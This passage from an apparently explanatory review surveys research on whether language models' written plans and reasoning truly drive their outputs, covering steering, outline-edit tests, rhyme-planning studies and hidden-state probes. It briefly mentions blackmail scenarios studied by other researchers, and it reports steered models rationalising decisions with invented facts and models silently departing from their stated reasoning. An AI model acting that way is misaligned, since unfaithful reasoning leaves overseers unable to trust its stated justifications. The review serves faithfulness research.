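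High probe accuracy before the reasoning also has more than one explanation. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools, so a probe could do well partly by detecting an empty list. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes a similar point about hidden states that reveal a model's future options. Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier is a useful check. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can choose not to act, a text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.63. Probes did no better through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, then reached 0.98 at the end. In that setting, the probes showed no sign of an early decision beyond what could be predicted from the text.

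To test for a causal effect, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a steering vector from the states just before the reasoning and used it to push the models towards or away from a tool call. They reported that between 7% and 79% of decisions flipped, depending on the model and benchmark. The strongest push they tried gave these results, with 100 cases in each cell:

| Model | Benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
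|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A steering vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none of the decisions, so the effect depended on the vector's direction. But most attempts to steer GLM-Z1-9B's decisions on When2Call failed, even though probes could predict those decisions very well.

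When steering flipped a decision, the reasoning usually supported the new decision. A user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool it had was a volume control. Without steering, it replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that the volume control might be what the user wanted and set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the changes. They agreed on 58 cases in which steering induced Qwen3-4B to call a tool on When2Call, and attributed 53 of them to invented facts, settings or intentions. When steering prevented a call, the reasoning more often went back and forth at length before rejecting the call.

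### What the steering experiments leave open

Both studies took their vectors from hidden states before the reasoning, but neither added them only at those states. Cox and colleagues added the vector at every token after the prompt, including those that stated the final answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues added it both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote. A flipped answer could therefore come from changing an early decision, from adding the vector repeatedly during the reasoning, or from biasing the model towards one word when it stated its answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested no longer adding the vector before the model reaches its final answer. That would rule out a bias at the answer itself but not the effect of adding the vector during the reasoning. Changing only the state at the end of the prompt, much as Ma and Rui did at the line break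 in their couplets, would better test pre-commitment.

One result suggests that steering a model during its reasoning affects its decision. At the highest strength, steering flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions towards a tool call on When2Call when the model reasoned first, but only 29% when it didn't. If the model decided before reasoning and then only justified its decision, we would expect reasoning to make little difference. The effect may have been larger because steering was applied to more tokens, or because the steered reasoning itself led the model towards a tool call.

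For the same reason, rationalised flips don't prove that the decision caused the reasoning. The argument about the volume control may have led to the tool call. A researcher could check by pasting the steered reasoning into an unsteered run, as Macar and colleagues did with hinted reasoning. If the model still called the tool, the written argument would be enough to produce the decision without the vector.

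The model's state at the end of a prompt is the same in every run, so a probe at that position can't do better than chance on a prompt that leads to "yes" half the time. A near-perfect AUC therefore implies that most of the questions had nearly fixed answers. A researcher could confirm this more simply by running each prompt many times.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, applied both approaches to the question of whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Across 210 runs with five sets of instructions, Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times. The rate was at least 85% under every set, whether or not the model reasoned first. Jo then used a second language model, trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states, to interpret Qwen3-8B's state just before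 it gave its recommendation. The second model's output was "walk" in ten of 16 runs that ended with walking and in five of six that ended with driving, compared with 17% of the time on unrelated prompts. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a model can lean towards one answer before it responds and still give the other.

The choices in both larger studies were also binary. They are reasonably comparable to choosing between two bids, but less so to choosing the length of the contract or deciding to leave out an abandoned project, where the model has many options that nobody has listed in advance.

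Neither study used outlines. An outline states the choice early, and the model can refer to it throughout the report, whereas the reasoning in these experiments led straight to a short answer. The closest test is probably Cox and colleagues' use of misleading reasoning, which gave a model that leaned towards one answer a text that implied the other. The model gave the answer the text implied at least half the time on anachronisms, but no more than 38% of the time on social judgements. An outline that names Bid B might similarly override a lean towards Bid A in some cases but not others, even if a probe could detect the lean equally well in all of them.

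## Testing dependence by editing or removing the plan

An *edit test* is the direct way to find out whether an outline can override a lean towards Bid A. A researcher keeps the prompt fixed, changes the explicit plan, and checks whether the output changes as the edit implies.

### Changing one line of the outline

For the two bids, the test goes as follows:

1. Run the clerk's prompt and save the outline, which ends with "recommend Bid A".
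2. Make a copy that ends with "recommend Bid B" and is otherwise identical.
3. Give the model the original prompt followed by the edited outline, placed where its own outline would be, so that it continues as if it had written the edited version.
4. Let it write the report, and record which bid the report recommends.
5. Do the same with the unedited outline, and repeat both many times.

This measures production, and the result is a difference between two probabilities:

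edit effect = P(report recommends A | outline names A) − P(report recommends A | outline names B)

An effect of 1 means the report always follows the line, and 0 means the line makes no difference. The unedited outline has to go through the same procedure because reports don't always follow it either.

A researcher can also remove the outline and ask for the report directly, but this measures something different from editing the outline.

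### Reliance and susceptibility

A model shows *reliance* on a plan if its output changes or gets worse when the plan is missing. It shows *susceptibility* if its output changes when someone inserts a misleading plan. Each invented figure below is the share of reports that recommend Bid A.

| Situation | Own outline | No outline | Outline edited to name B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid A is plainly cheaper | 100% | 100% | 15% |
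| The outline works out complicated fees | 95% | 55% | 90% |

When Bid A is plainly cheaper, the model doesn't need the outline but follows it anyway, so it is susceptible to the outline without being reliant on it. This happened in practice on Cox and colleagues' anachronism questions, where misleading reasoning changed far more answers than removing the reasoning did.

When the fees are complicated, the outline contains a calculation showing that Bid A costs less. Without the outline, the model is close to guessing. But if the researcher changes only the last line, the model can still see the calculation and recommends Bid A. The model relies on the outline even though this edit doesn't change its recommendation. Editing the figures might have changed it.

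Reasoning models often recover from errors inserted into their mathematical working. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open models on 600 competition problems that all of them had solved. They inserted wrong steps, invented facts or irrelevant text, and sampled eight continuations each time. Usually, most of the continuations still reached the right answer, although recovering could more than triple the length of the reasoning. Models of this size probably need written working to solve such problems, but one bad step rarely led them to a wrong answer.

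Removing the outline also gives results that are hard to interpret, because the model may do the fee calculation in the report instead. Deletion also shortens the text and shifts the position of every later token, and traces of the plan may remain elsewhere.

In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) replayed an agent's actions in simulated household tasks with and without its plan and compared the hidden states. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average cosine distance between them (0 means that two vectors point the same way) was 0.45 before the first action after the plan and 0.11 before the second. The drop doesn't show that the agent stopped using its plan, because its later remarks, which were kept in both versions, repeated parts of the plan.

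For the council's report, the outline should be removed before the writing starts, because a half-written report already reflects the outline. Mehta and Datta recommend comparisons with filler of the same length, shuffled plans and paraphrases of the plan.

### From short reasoning to thinking drafts

These tests began with written reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. In a separate test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. In seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with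 175 billion.

Measuring reliance by accuracy gain and by sensitivity to truncation can give different results. On one set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point, yet the answers were more sensitive to truncating the reasoning than on any other task except algebra, so the reasoning was changing answers without improving them much overall.

Thinking drafts are closer to outlines, because a reasoning model writes a long draft and then a separate answer, often with an explanation. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, gave six models finished drafts with a wrong conclusion added at the end. Some conclusions were only stated, while others came with an argument written by GPT-4o-mini. The models then either answered freely or had to answer immediately.

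The table shows how often the answer matched the altered conclusion on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. All three models derive from the base model Qwen2.5-32B.

| Model | Asserted, free answer | Asserted, immediate answer | Argued, free answer | Argued, immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 17% | 40% | 43% | 63% |
| OR1 | 15% | 24% | 28% | 54% |
| QwQ | 17% | 12% | 21% | 28% |

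On easier factual questions, R1-32B followed the altered conclusions 82% of the time on average, compared with 50% for OR1 and 13% for QwQ. All three share the same base model, so later training must account for most of these differences. OR1 is R1-32B after further reinforcement learning, and it followed the altered conclusions less often than R1-32B on both sets of questions.

The models usually followed the draft less when they could write an explanation first. (Xiong and colleagues use "draft reliance" in a different sense, for agreement between the answer a model gives when free to explain first and the answer it gives immediately.) A model has far more room to depart from its plan in a report than in a short explanation, so it may override an edited outline more easily than an edited draft.

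The wording of the edit also mattered. In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues inserted a false restatement of the answer options partway through the draft. They counted a response as faithful if the model openly rejected the restatement and kept its conclusion, or accepted it and changed its conclusion to match. When the insertion relabelled the options, QwQ was faithful 40% of the time if the text read like an ordinary step, and 69% if it was introduced as "a reliable external correction".

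### When a rule fixes the right answer

In most of these experiments, it is debatable what the model should have done after the edit. Somov and colleagues avoided this by choosing four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate structure into the answer:

- In RiceChem, the model grades a student's chemistry answer with a true-or-false checklist, and the grade is the number of items marked true.
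- In AVeriTeC, it answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, and the answers determine whether the claim is supported or refuted.
- In TabFact, it writes a formal query to check a statement against a table, and the result of the query is the verdict.
- In CRUXEval, it traces a short Python program line by line, and the final values determine the output.

One program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace contains y = 4 and the output is 8. If the researcher changes the trace to y = 7, a model that uses the trace should answer 14. A model that still answers 8 has probably worked from the program instead.

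Somov and colleagues replaced the model's structure with the correct one when it was wrong (a *correction*) and introduced an error when it was right (a *counterfactual edit*). In one chemistry example, they changed one of seven true items to false, and Qwen3-8B's grade fell from 7 to 6. In another, the corrected checklist had only two true items, and the model lowered its grade from 6 to 2.

Write *m* for the model's structure, *y* for its answer, and C for the rule. After the edit these become *m*\* and *y*\*. The two scores are:

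self-consistency = share of cases where *y* = C(*m*)

strong faithfulness = share of cases where *y* = C(*m*) and *y*\* = C(*m*\*)

Self-consistency is a form of plan adherence because it compares the answer with the structure the model wrote. Strong faithfulness adds a test that edits this structure. Somov and colleagues ran twelve models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and turning off any built-in reasoning mode. Each table cell shows self-consistency first and strong faithfulness second.

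| Model | RiceChem | AVeriTeC | TabFact | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3 7B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.87 / 0.76 | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.46 / 0.29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.85 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.57 / 0.47 | 0.66 / 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.81 / 0.59 | 0.47 / 0.35 | 0.60 / 0.43 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.83 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.10 | 0.66 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.16 |

Across all twelve models, the gap between the two scores averaged about 18 to 23 points on every benchmark except TabFact. The gap was smaller on TabFact because the models' verdicts often contradicted their own queries before any edit, so their scores started low and could not drop much. The smaller gap therefore doesn't indicate greater faithfulness. Llama-3.2-3B scored zero on both measures there, so it had no gap.

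Dividing strong faithfulness by self-consistency avoids this problem. On code traces, Llama-3.1-70B followed the edit in 72% of the cases where its answer had originally matched its trace, compared with 22% for Qwen3-235B. Yet Qwen3-235B had the highest self-consistency of all twelve models on this task. It can often work out the program's result without the trace, so it may derive both the trace and the answer directly from the program.

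The fact-checking results also show that a model can be susceptible to changes in a checklist without relying on it to answer correctly. Falcon-3 7B judged 93% of claims correctly with no checklist and only 56% with one, so it hardly needed the checklist. But after the checklist was edited, 83% of the model's verdicts matched the one the edited checklist implied.

### Errors spread more easily than corrections

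Most models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections, especially on RiceChem and TabFact. This is surprising because a correction agrees with the original input, while a counterfactual edit contradicts it. It is also a problem for a doctor or teacher who wants to fix a model's mistakes by editing its checklist.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because corrections apply only to cases the model got wrong and counterfactual edits only to cases it got right. If the model misread a student's answer when filling in the checklist, it may misread it again when grading, which would make the correction less effective. Some of the asymmetry could therefore arise because the corrected cases are harder, rather than from the direction of the edit.

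*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a robot model that writes out its reasoning before it moves. When the instruction named the wrong thing, correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. Making the same swap in the reasoning while the instruction was correct lowered success by only 20.8 points. Robot control differs greatly from report writing, but the result suggests that the asymmetry isn't universal.

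### Tools, stronger instructions and training

A model may also fail an edit test because it can't apply the rule. For example, it might accept the edited checklist but miscount the true items. To remove this difficulty, Somov and colleagues had the model pass its checklist, query or trace to a software tool that calculated the answer. In most cases the gap fell below 0.03. Two small models kept sizeable gaps on RiceChem because they struggled to write a correct tool call.

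Somov and colleagues concluded that the gap came largely from the difficulty of applying the rule, except on code traces, where they attributed it to capable models bypassing the trace. The experiment can't really separate these explanations, because the tool both does the calculation for the model and prevents it from answering from the original input. A cleaner test of the model's ability to apply the rule would give it a completed checklist without the student's answer and ask for the grade.

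The tool also lowered average accuracy from 0.40 to 0.30 on code and from 0.49 to 0.28 on tables. If the answer has to follow the intermediate structure, a model that produces a bad structure can no longer reach the right answer by guessing.

Stronger instructions had mixed effects. The most forceful version told the model to treat the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", even against common sense. This raised strong faithfulness on fact-checking from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1-70B, but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-235B's strong faithfulness fell to 0.01 and its accuracy to zero. Because there were only two possible verdicts, zero accuracy suggests that the model had stopped giving usable verdicts rather than that it was resisting the edits. The instructions hardly helped on code traces.

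Finally, Somov and colleagues trained two models with preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to favour one kind over the other. In each pair, the preferred answer followed the edited structure and the other kept the original prediction. Qwen3-8B's strong faithfulness rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem and from 0.30 to 0.37 on CRUXEval.

On fact-checking, the same training raised the model's self-consistency from 0.72 to 0.93 and its accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92, while strong faithfulness fell slightly, from 0.31 to 0.29. The model became much better at matching its own checklist but no more likely to follow an edited one, a problem that measuring adherence alone would have missed.

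### Edits the model would not have written

An edited outline may be unlike anything the model would produce. If three lines support Bid A and the fourth recommends Bid B, the model may treat the fourth as a mistake and correct it.

In their blackmail scenarios, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns, among other things. Sentences written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in another context had little effect on the model's decision. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects. An edit test that finds little effect may therefore underestimate how much a model depends on its own plan.

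It isn't clear that models consciously notice such edits, or do anything like it. Some researchers have asked them directly. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), for example, warns the model that someone may alter its reasoning and asks it to answer yes or no on whether that happened. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) reports that earlier studies of this kind found modest detection rates, and that models tend to answer "yes" to such questions anyway. But a model could give an odd sentence less weight without being able to report that anything was wrong.

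For the council's outline, the researcher can keep the first three lines and resample the fourth until the model itself writes "recommend Bid B". If the bids are close, this takes only a few attempts. If the model writes it only once in a hundred attempts on average, the prompt nearly determines what the outline will recommend.

### Overruling a bad plan

Ignoring a wrong plan may be the correct behavior. Von Recum and colleagues treated recovery from inserted errors as a strength, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledged that departing from a wrong draft can improve accuracy.

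Han, Lee and Do (2026) built *RFEval*, a benchmark of 7,186 questions that distinguishes explained from unexplained departures. They started each model's reasoning with a flawed argument and used a judge model to record which answer each part of the output supported. A model that abandoned the argument still counted as consistent if it identified the flaw, but it failed if it began supporting a different answer without comment.

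The twelve models that Han and colleagues tested failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly through unexplained switches. The models did best on legal questions, passing 70% of the time, and worst on code, at 24%. The researchers suggested that legal questions leave room for several defensible positions, whereas an error in code forces a model to change course. Report writing is probably more like the legal questions.

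Their full score is flawed for this purpose because it also requires the inserted argument to change the position the model would otherwise have taken. A model therefore fails if it points out the flaw in the argument and returns to its usual answer, although a councillor may want exactly that. Counting followed edits, explained departures and silent departures separately would be better.

### What a successful edit leaves open

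The prompt may determine what the outline recommends in an unedited run, even if every report follows the edited outline. An edit test can't reveal this, so the researcher also has to sample outlines from the unchanged prompt.

An edit also creates a conflict that ordinary runs may not contain. When the prompt and the outline both favour Bid A, the model can follow both. The test shows which one the model follows when they disagree, but the other may still influence the output when they agree.

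### Editing an outline for an essay or report

The same outline can lead to more than one acceptable report, so the researcher has to decide in advance what each edit to the outline should change. Swapping the recommended bid for another should change the recommendation but not the prices quoted from the bids. Reordering the comparisons should change the order of the sections, and if the recommendation also changes, that counts as a separate finding.

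The best test cases are those where a competent official could defend either bid. The model then has no error to correct, so ignoring the edit is harder to justify. Half of the edits should go from A to B and half from B to A, so that a fixed preference for one bid isn't mistaken for following the outline. For much the same reason, Han and colleagues counted only cases where the inserted argument opposed the model's own answer. This left fewer than half of the cases on one task, judging whether a paper should be accepted.

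Someone also has to identify the recommendation in the finished report. A judge model can do this, but it shouldn't see the outline, which may bias its reading. Han and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 1,035 decisions and found close agreement, with an F1 of 0.95 for identifying which answer a passage supported. Reports that recommend Bid A "subject to further checks" would be harder to classify and need their own category.

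The researcher should also test paraphrases of the outline. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing barely affected accuracy, but von Recum and colleagues found that it made reasoning models less accurate, apparently because it removed expressions of doubt such as "wait". If paraphrasing the outline changes the recommendation in 10% of reports and editing its content changes it in 12%, the edit provides very little evidence that the recommendation depends on that content.

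Sampling noise also limits this test. With 100 reports for each version of the outline, the standard error of the edit effect can be as high as 7 percentage points, so an effect of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

The edited outline has to appear as the model's own text, but some commercial services don't allow users to alter a model's reasoning. Han and colleagues tried to get around this by putting the altered reasoning in the conversation, but the models often treated it as something the user had written. An outline supplied this way would have the same problem.

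## What hidden states settle while the text is being written

A latent plan has no words, so it can't be tested by editing its text. Instead, researchers look for a hidden state that represents something the model has yet to write, alter that state, and check whether the later text changes with it. Much of this work uses rhyming couplets. The second line has an obvious goal, which is to end with a rhyme, and the model is fairly free to choose the words leading up to it.

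### A carrot and a rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied couplets written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's summary, the researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

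The researchers found signs of planning at the line break. They looked at *features*, which are directions in the hidden states that tend to be active for one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. When they injected a feature for "green", the model wrote "green" instead of a word that rhymed.

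Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, called these examples persuasive but few, and noted that outsiders can't reproduce them because the model is closed. Later studies have therefore used open models.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen used the couplet result to define a latent plan as a hidden-state representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions. In *forward planning*, the representation causes the model to output that word or concept somewhere beyond the next token. In *backward planning*, it also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word or concept.

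They give "The capital of Texas is Austin" as an example that meets only the first condition. The hidden state at "Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation might stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was called, so this isn't backward planning.

Backward planning is the more worrying condition for the councillor. Suppose the model represents "Bid A" early in the report, and this leads it to write at length about price, where Bid A is stronger, and say little about track records. The comparison would look like the reason for the recommendation, even though the early representation of "Bid A" had shaped it.

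Hanna and Ameisen looked for both conditions in the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on a noun the model hasn't written yet. They wrote 458 prompts that described a profession or an object, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. About three-quarters of the prompts required "a", and all five models usually got these right. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model was right on more than 80% of the prompts that required "an".

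Failure to find the noun doesn't fully explain the smaller models' errors. On a similar task about counting animals, they worked out the right number but produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen looked inside the models with *transcoders*, auxiliary networks trained to reproduce the output of a model's MLP layers using few active features. In the largest model, features for "accountant" strengthened others that promoted "an". Setting such noun features to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases the model had got wrong, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect on prompts that required "a", perhaps because a model that writes "a" by default doesn't need a plan to do so.

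When Hanna and Ameisen held all the model's other features fixed, boosting the vector for "accountant" had much less effect on "an". This suggests that the effect doesn't come mainly from a resemblance between the two words' vectors. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that explanation is less plausible for "is 1" in the counting task, where they found the same pattern. In both tasks, though, the model plans only one word beyond the next.

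Longer plans were much rarer. When the Qwen3 models completed couplets, they usually began the second line with little sign of planning. Features that signalled the approaching end of that line then made the models attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for that sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they took the second lines written with and without this steering, removed the last word of each, and asked the steered model to fill it in. It was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme in either line, so although steering had changed the earlier words, those changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely.

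There were a few exceptions. In some couplets by the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote "in the night". Boosting such features in simple prose sometimes produced the whole phrase, more often in larger models, but most outputs didn't adapt this way.

### Five attention heads in one model

The Qwen3 models kept the rhyme at the end of the first line and used it from there when generating the rhyming word. Ma and Rui tested whether any open model instead moves the rhyme forward to the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to. Their probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, but patching that position redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of completions.

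The patching results show that the move happens around layer 30 of 62 in that model. Before that point, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme and patching the line break did little. After it, the reverse was true. Ma and Rui also patched every layer of the line break at once, in case the information was spread across layers. This redirected 67% of rhymes in Gemma-3-27B and no more than 7% in any of the other 13 models they tested.

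They traced the move to a handful of *attention heads*, the parallel units within an attention layer that each draw on their own selection of earlier tokens. They chose the heads that attended most strongly from the line break to the last word. Patching the top one, two or three had almost no effect, but patching the top five redirected 46% of rhymes. A stricter version, which isolated the information those five heads carried from the last word, redirected 57%, or about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

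The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with rates from 40% to 90% for individual pairs and a confidence interval from 48% to 78%. The experiment is good evidence that the state at the line break helps determine the rhyme. Because the prompts included the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", it provides little evidence about whether that state also affects the words leading up to the rhyme. In Hanna and Ameisen's terms, it tests forward planning much more than backward planning.

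### Why another study found planning everywhere

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that implicit planning is universal, present even in the smallest. Most of the apparent disagreement with the other two studies comes from differences in where each group intervened and what it counted as a plan.

Maar and colleagues used steering vectors to push a couplet from rhymes like "sick" to rhymes like "pain". They added each vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. In a couplet that began "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", steering changed the wording the model favoured for the second line from "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain".

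Steering at the last word worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui got the same result for Gemma3 27B and didn't test Gemma2 9B, so the two sets of measurements largely agree. The two papers differ on what results at the last word can show.

Steering at that position usually worked best in the lower layers, where the hidden state still mostly represents the word itself. Changing it is close to replacing "brick" with "rain" in the prompt. A model that made no plan and used the first line only when it had to produce a rhyme would respond in the same way. Ma and Rui therefore treated successful steering at the last word as a sign that the model was relying on the prompt, whereas Maar and colleagues treated it as evidence of a plan.

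Maar and colleagues had separate evidence for backward planning. They took the second lines of couplets, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the gap. In every model, the word it chose belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have carried some information about the rhyme. Lines written under steering indicated the rhyme the model had been steered towards about as well.

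Hanna and Ameisen's test left the first line in place and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme. The model could then find a suitable word after almost any wording, which would make small differences in preparation hard to detect. The test by Maar and colleagues is probably more sensitive, but a positive result is also easier to explain without a plan. A model could attend to "brick" before each word and slightly favour phrases that lead to that sound, without ever representing "trick". Whether this counts as planning depends largely on how planning is defined.

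The groups' results on "a" and "an" are also compatible. Maar and colleagues found that steering towards a different noun shifted the use of the two articles in all 23 models. A small model can show such a shift and still write "a" nearly every time. Hanna and Ameisen themselves found weak planning features in models that mostly chose the wrong article.

A stricter definition of planning gives fewer positive cases. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) required a feature that promotes a future word. Suppressing that feature had to change the next word, change at least one word between it and the future word, and remove the future word from the output. Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but none of its features met these requirements. The features for "habit" had an effect only just before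 the model wrote that word.

The same model did pass on some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. When the model was about to write a comma, a feature already promoted the "1" that would come several tokens later. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. On other tasks, and sometimes at the next token in the same task, Nainani and colleagues found no such plan.

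The couplets resemble a report with an outline because the first line is visible text that constrains what comes later. Most of the open models seem to look back at that line when they need it rather than carry its implications forward. A model with the council's outline could similarly write the price comparison with no representation of "Bid A" as the winner, then look up the fourth line of the outline when it reaches the recommendation. The outline would then determine the recommendation without having slanted the comparison.

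### From the next word to the whole response

A recommendation comes hundreds of tokens after the prompt, much later than a rhyme. To study planning at this scale, Dong, Zhou and colleagues recorded hidden states at the end of the prompt in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025). They trained small networks, called probes, to predict properties of the whole response: its length, the number of steps in a maths solution, which animal would appear in a story, which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, and whether its answers would be correct. The probes did better than chance on all of these, and usually also did so on questions from a different dataset.

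The models were also asked to predict the length of their own responses and the animals in their own stories, and they did much worse than the probes. Models without chat training were close to chance or worse, and those with it were only slightly better. This bears directly on plan faithfulness because such a prediction is a very short explicit plan. The hidden states contained information about the coming text that the models' predictions did not accurately reflect.

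Dong and colleagues called successful prediction "response planning", but Hanna and Ameisen objected that decoding alone is not enough to show planning. For example, a request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for the name of a capital city, so a probe that only recognised the type of request would predict response length quite well.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. Their probes matched the original results on Llama-3 8B, the one model that both groups tested, but did worse on most of the Qwen3 models. They then replaced the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the other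 prompt's animal, and most kept their original one. The sentences also didn't prepare for a particular animal. For example, one introduced "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would fit many other animals.

This intervention changed only one position, so the model could still use the story's first sentence and may not have worked out which animal suited the story until it reached the noun. Because the researchers used greedy decoding, the prompt determined the animal, and a probe could predict it from the same clues even if the model hadn't chosen it by the end of the prompt. Similarly, a large price difference could make Bid A certain from the start even if the model doesn't compare the prices until halfway through the report.

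In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode the content of a whole paragraph from the hidden states at the paragraph break before it, in a text by Llama-3.2-3B. They used two methods. One copied the states into an almost empty prompt and let the model continue. The other translated them into a vector that a separate system could decode as a paragraph. They then compared the results with the paragraph that actually came next.

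| Source of the decoded text | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Almost empty prompt | 0.20 |
| States copied into that prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| States translated by the second method | 0.55 |
| Full preceding text | 0.82 |

The state at the break was therefore about as informative as the next five tokens. It usually revealed the general subject and sometimes a few details. The first method does involve an intervention, but it shows only what the state can produce when the model has no other context. In the original run, the model also had the prompt and all earlier paragraphs.

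Results for outlines were weaker. Pochinkov and colleagues had another model outline each finished response in bullet points, then tried to predict that outline from the hidden states just after the prompt. The predicted outline matched the real one's subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, which isn't surprising because the prompt often makes the subject clear. Only 24% of the predicted outlines shared even minimal details with the real ones.

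They also examined when information about the next paragraph appears. In texts by Gemma-2-9B that changed topic, such as from blockchain to Mayan architecture, the similarity between the decoded text and the second topic averaged 0.12 shortly before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. So the model seemed to process mainly the current paragraph until the next one began. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports a similar bias towards recent material. Predictions drew most on recent computations, although earlier ones still carried some information, and how far ahead the model planned depended on the task.

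A written outline can strongly influence a model of this scale even though its latent planning is weak. The model can look up the next item at each paragraph break, so it doesn't have to keep the remaining sections in its hidden states. Weak latent planning may even make a strong influence from the outline more likely.

These short horizons may not apply to the best current models. Hanna and Ameisen found stronger signs of planning in the larger models within a family, as did Dong and colleagues, and every model in these studies is much less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

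### How long a written plan affects later steps

If a model uses its plan only when needed, the plan's effect on hidden states should vary over the output. Mehta and Datta measured this effect by replaying household tasks with and without the agent's plan. They stopped the agent before its second action, asked it for a step-by-step plan, and kept the plan in only one of two versions of its history. They call this method *replay pairing*. The *contrast* is the cosine distance between the two versions' hidden states before each action.

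Before the plan, the two histories were identical and the contrast was practically zero. In Llama-3.1-70B, the contrast fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second, averaged over 80 tasks and 15 layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

Mehta and Datta were careful not to conclude that the agent had forgotten its plan. Besides the problems mentioned earlier (length, token positions and plan text repeated in later remarks), the two histories differ in conversation structure. More fundamentally, the plan is the most recent text in one history and absent from the other at the first action, but by the second action both histories end with the same remark, action and observation. Deleting an unrelated exchange, such as one about the weather, might produce much the same drop, so their suggested comparison with filler text is important.

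The size of the contrast doesn't measure its effect on the output either. Two outlines that are identical except that one says "A" and the other says "B" could produce very similar hidden states during a paragraph about track records and still lead to opposite recommendations.

In Qwen3-32B, which reasons at length before each action, the contrast instead grew, reaching about 0.13 by the last actions measured across 15 tasks. The comparison with Llama is loose because the tasks ran longer and the models differ in other ways, but a rapid decline clearly isn't universal. Reasoning models are also harder to test, because their reasoning repeats so much of the plan. Removing past reasoning from only one of the two histories itself creates a difference. In an early attempt with another model, the contrast was about 0.02 before the plan had appeared.

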